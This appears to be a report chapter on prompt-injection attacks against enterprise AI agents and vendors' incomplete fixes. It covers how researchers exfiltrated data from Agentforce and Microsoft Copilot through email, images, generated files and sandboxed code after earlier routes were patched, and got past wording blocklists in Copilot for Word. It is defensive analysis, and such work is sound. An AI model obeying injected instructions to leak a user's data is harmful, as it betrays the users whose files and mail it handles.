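Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. VentureBeat's headline, which says the data left "anyway", is easy to misread. Claw Times reported that the patch had not fully prevented data theft, but VentureBeat's article describes only the leak during Capsule's testing, which occurred despite Microsoft's warning. It reports no successful attack on the patched product.

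Salesforce is a clearer example of closing one route and leaving another open. In September 2025, Noma Labs showed that an injection could make an Agentforce agent leak data through a web address. Salesforce responded with an allowlist of trusted addresses. Capsule's attack then got data out by email, which the allowlist didn't cover. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said it had now "remediated the specific scenario described", a statement that doesn't cover other scenarios.

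The self-copying attack on Copilot for Word, which Håkon Måløy disclosed in July 2026, still worked after two fixes. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* gives the dates. Måløy reported the attack on 6 March. In early April, Microsoft released a mitigation that blocked his original wording, but he got past it with different wording the same week. On 14 July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. He succeeded again the next day, on the newer GPT-5.6, and then gave Microsoft two more weeks.

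The first repair was in effect a blocklist, and the second relied on better models. The attack remained possible after both, but The Next Web gives no success rate, so the second repair may have made the attack less reliable. The danger to any one reader is also limited, because the instructions spread only when somebody uses the infected document in another Copilot task.

A third obvious fix is to have a model check the document first. Måløy objects, much as Willison did in 2022, that the checker also reads the attacker's text. He compares this to running an unknown program to find out whether it is safe to run. The comparison is slightly too strong, since models usually read an injection without obeying it. But it explains why he expects one checker to need another, which he calls "LLMs all the way down".

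Microsoft 365 Copilot went through a longer cycle. On 3 December 2026, about a year after EchoLeak, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new ways for an email to make Copilot leak data without a click from the victim. The researchers were from the team that had found EchoLeak, and that team now belongs to the network security company Cato. The data could leave through an image, a document that Copilot had created, or code that Copilot ran in a sandbox (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). According to Cato, Microsoft's protection against injections blocked none of the three.

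| Product | Route found first | Repair | Route found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | A web address | Allowlist of trusted addresses | Email |
| Copilot for Word | Hidden text in a source document | Blocked the wording, then upgraded the model | The same route, with new wording |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A request the attacker could observe | Microsoft fixed the flaw | Images, generated files and code |

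Microsoft had closed all three ReLeak routes by 15 November, before the public disclosure, and customers had nothing to install. Cato knows of no customer who lost data. Patching ought to work this way, and it protects people from attacks that criminals might otherwise copy. But the researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made", because Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted text from legitimate instructions. Faisal points out that each ability Microsoft adds to Copilot may create another way for data to leak. The sandbox's network restrictions also had a gap, which shows that deterministic controls need as much scrutiny as models.

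Closing routes is attractive partly because it leaves the product intact. Schulhoff describes a similar series of reports and failed patches at Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent. He argues that the company could not permanently fix the problem without removing many of the browser's features. Vendors are reluctant to remove features while competitors are adding them. The Next Web reports that Microsoft's Copilot revenue rose 60% in a quarter, in the same week as news of the Word attack.

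### Who pays for a known weakness

A *bug bounty* is a reward a company pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Companies generally pay only for flaws they don't already know about, since they would otherwise pay many people for the same discovery. This rule fits prompt injection poorly, because a company can say it already knows about the underlying weakness even when a report describes a new way to exploit it.

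According to Willison, Anthropic paid Ayush Paul no bounty for the gap he found in Claude's web-fetching tool, saying it had already identified the gap internally. Paul's case concerned one specific flaw and doesn't show that Anthropic excludes injections in general. Anthropic also declined to treat Rehberger's finding about auto mode as a vulnerability. PromptArmor published without a private report because of Google's warning to Antigravity users.

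Each company had a reasonable argument, but a researcher who expects neither money nor a fix has less reason to report privately, and customers may then learn of an attack at the same time as criminals. The label also affects who has to fix the problem. Salesforce called the leak that Capsule found "configuration-specific" and pointed to a setting that requires human approval. When a leak is treated as a configuration issue instead of a product flaw, each customer has to find the right setting because the vendor isn't expected to repair the product.

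### Guidance and what organisations deploy

Official guidance is ahead of much of the market. The first entry in OWASP's separate list of risks for agents is "Agent Goal Hijack", the category to which VentureBeat assigns the Copilot Studio flaw. The name describes what happens to the agent's task, whereas "injection" suggests a comparison with malformed input. The NCSC's advice already includes the option of not using a language model. Microsoft wrote in June 2026 that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary", which contradicts anyone who still offers a warning in the prompt as a solution.

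How many organisations follow such guidance is unclear, because sales figures for assistants don't show which protections employers have set up. Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, told VentureBeat that organisations clone their employees' accounts for agents, and that the agents use far more of the permissions than a person would. An employee with access to 40,000 files may open only a dozen in a day, while an agent can search them all in minutes. If McGladrey is right, giving the agent its user's permissions is common practice, often without any limit on what it may do with them. This is one expert's impression, and a proper survey would need to establish what each control is for as well as whether it is switched on.

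Default settings probably matter more than guidance, because many customers never change them. OpenAI leaves Lockdown Mode off unless a user or administrator turns it on. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the setting is "not meant for everyone" because it removes useful features, and recommended it to people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk. But a person can be at higher risk without knowing it, for example after being copied into a confidential email thread. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't give robust protection against a determined data thief.

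An exception to a default can defeat it. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work that could send messages to its user's own inbox without asking for approval. The messages could contain images from outside servers, and opening a message could send an attacker links to the user's files, even though the recipient was the owner of the data.

According to Claw Times, Salesforce changed its default after Capsule's disclosure and now requires a person to confirm an agent's emails unless the customer turns confirmation off. Paz had already objected that someone who must approve every operation is "just a human clicking through the agent's actions". His company sells an automated alternative, but the approval fatigue among Claude Code's users supports his objection.
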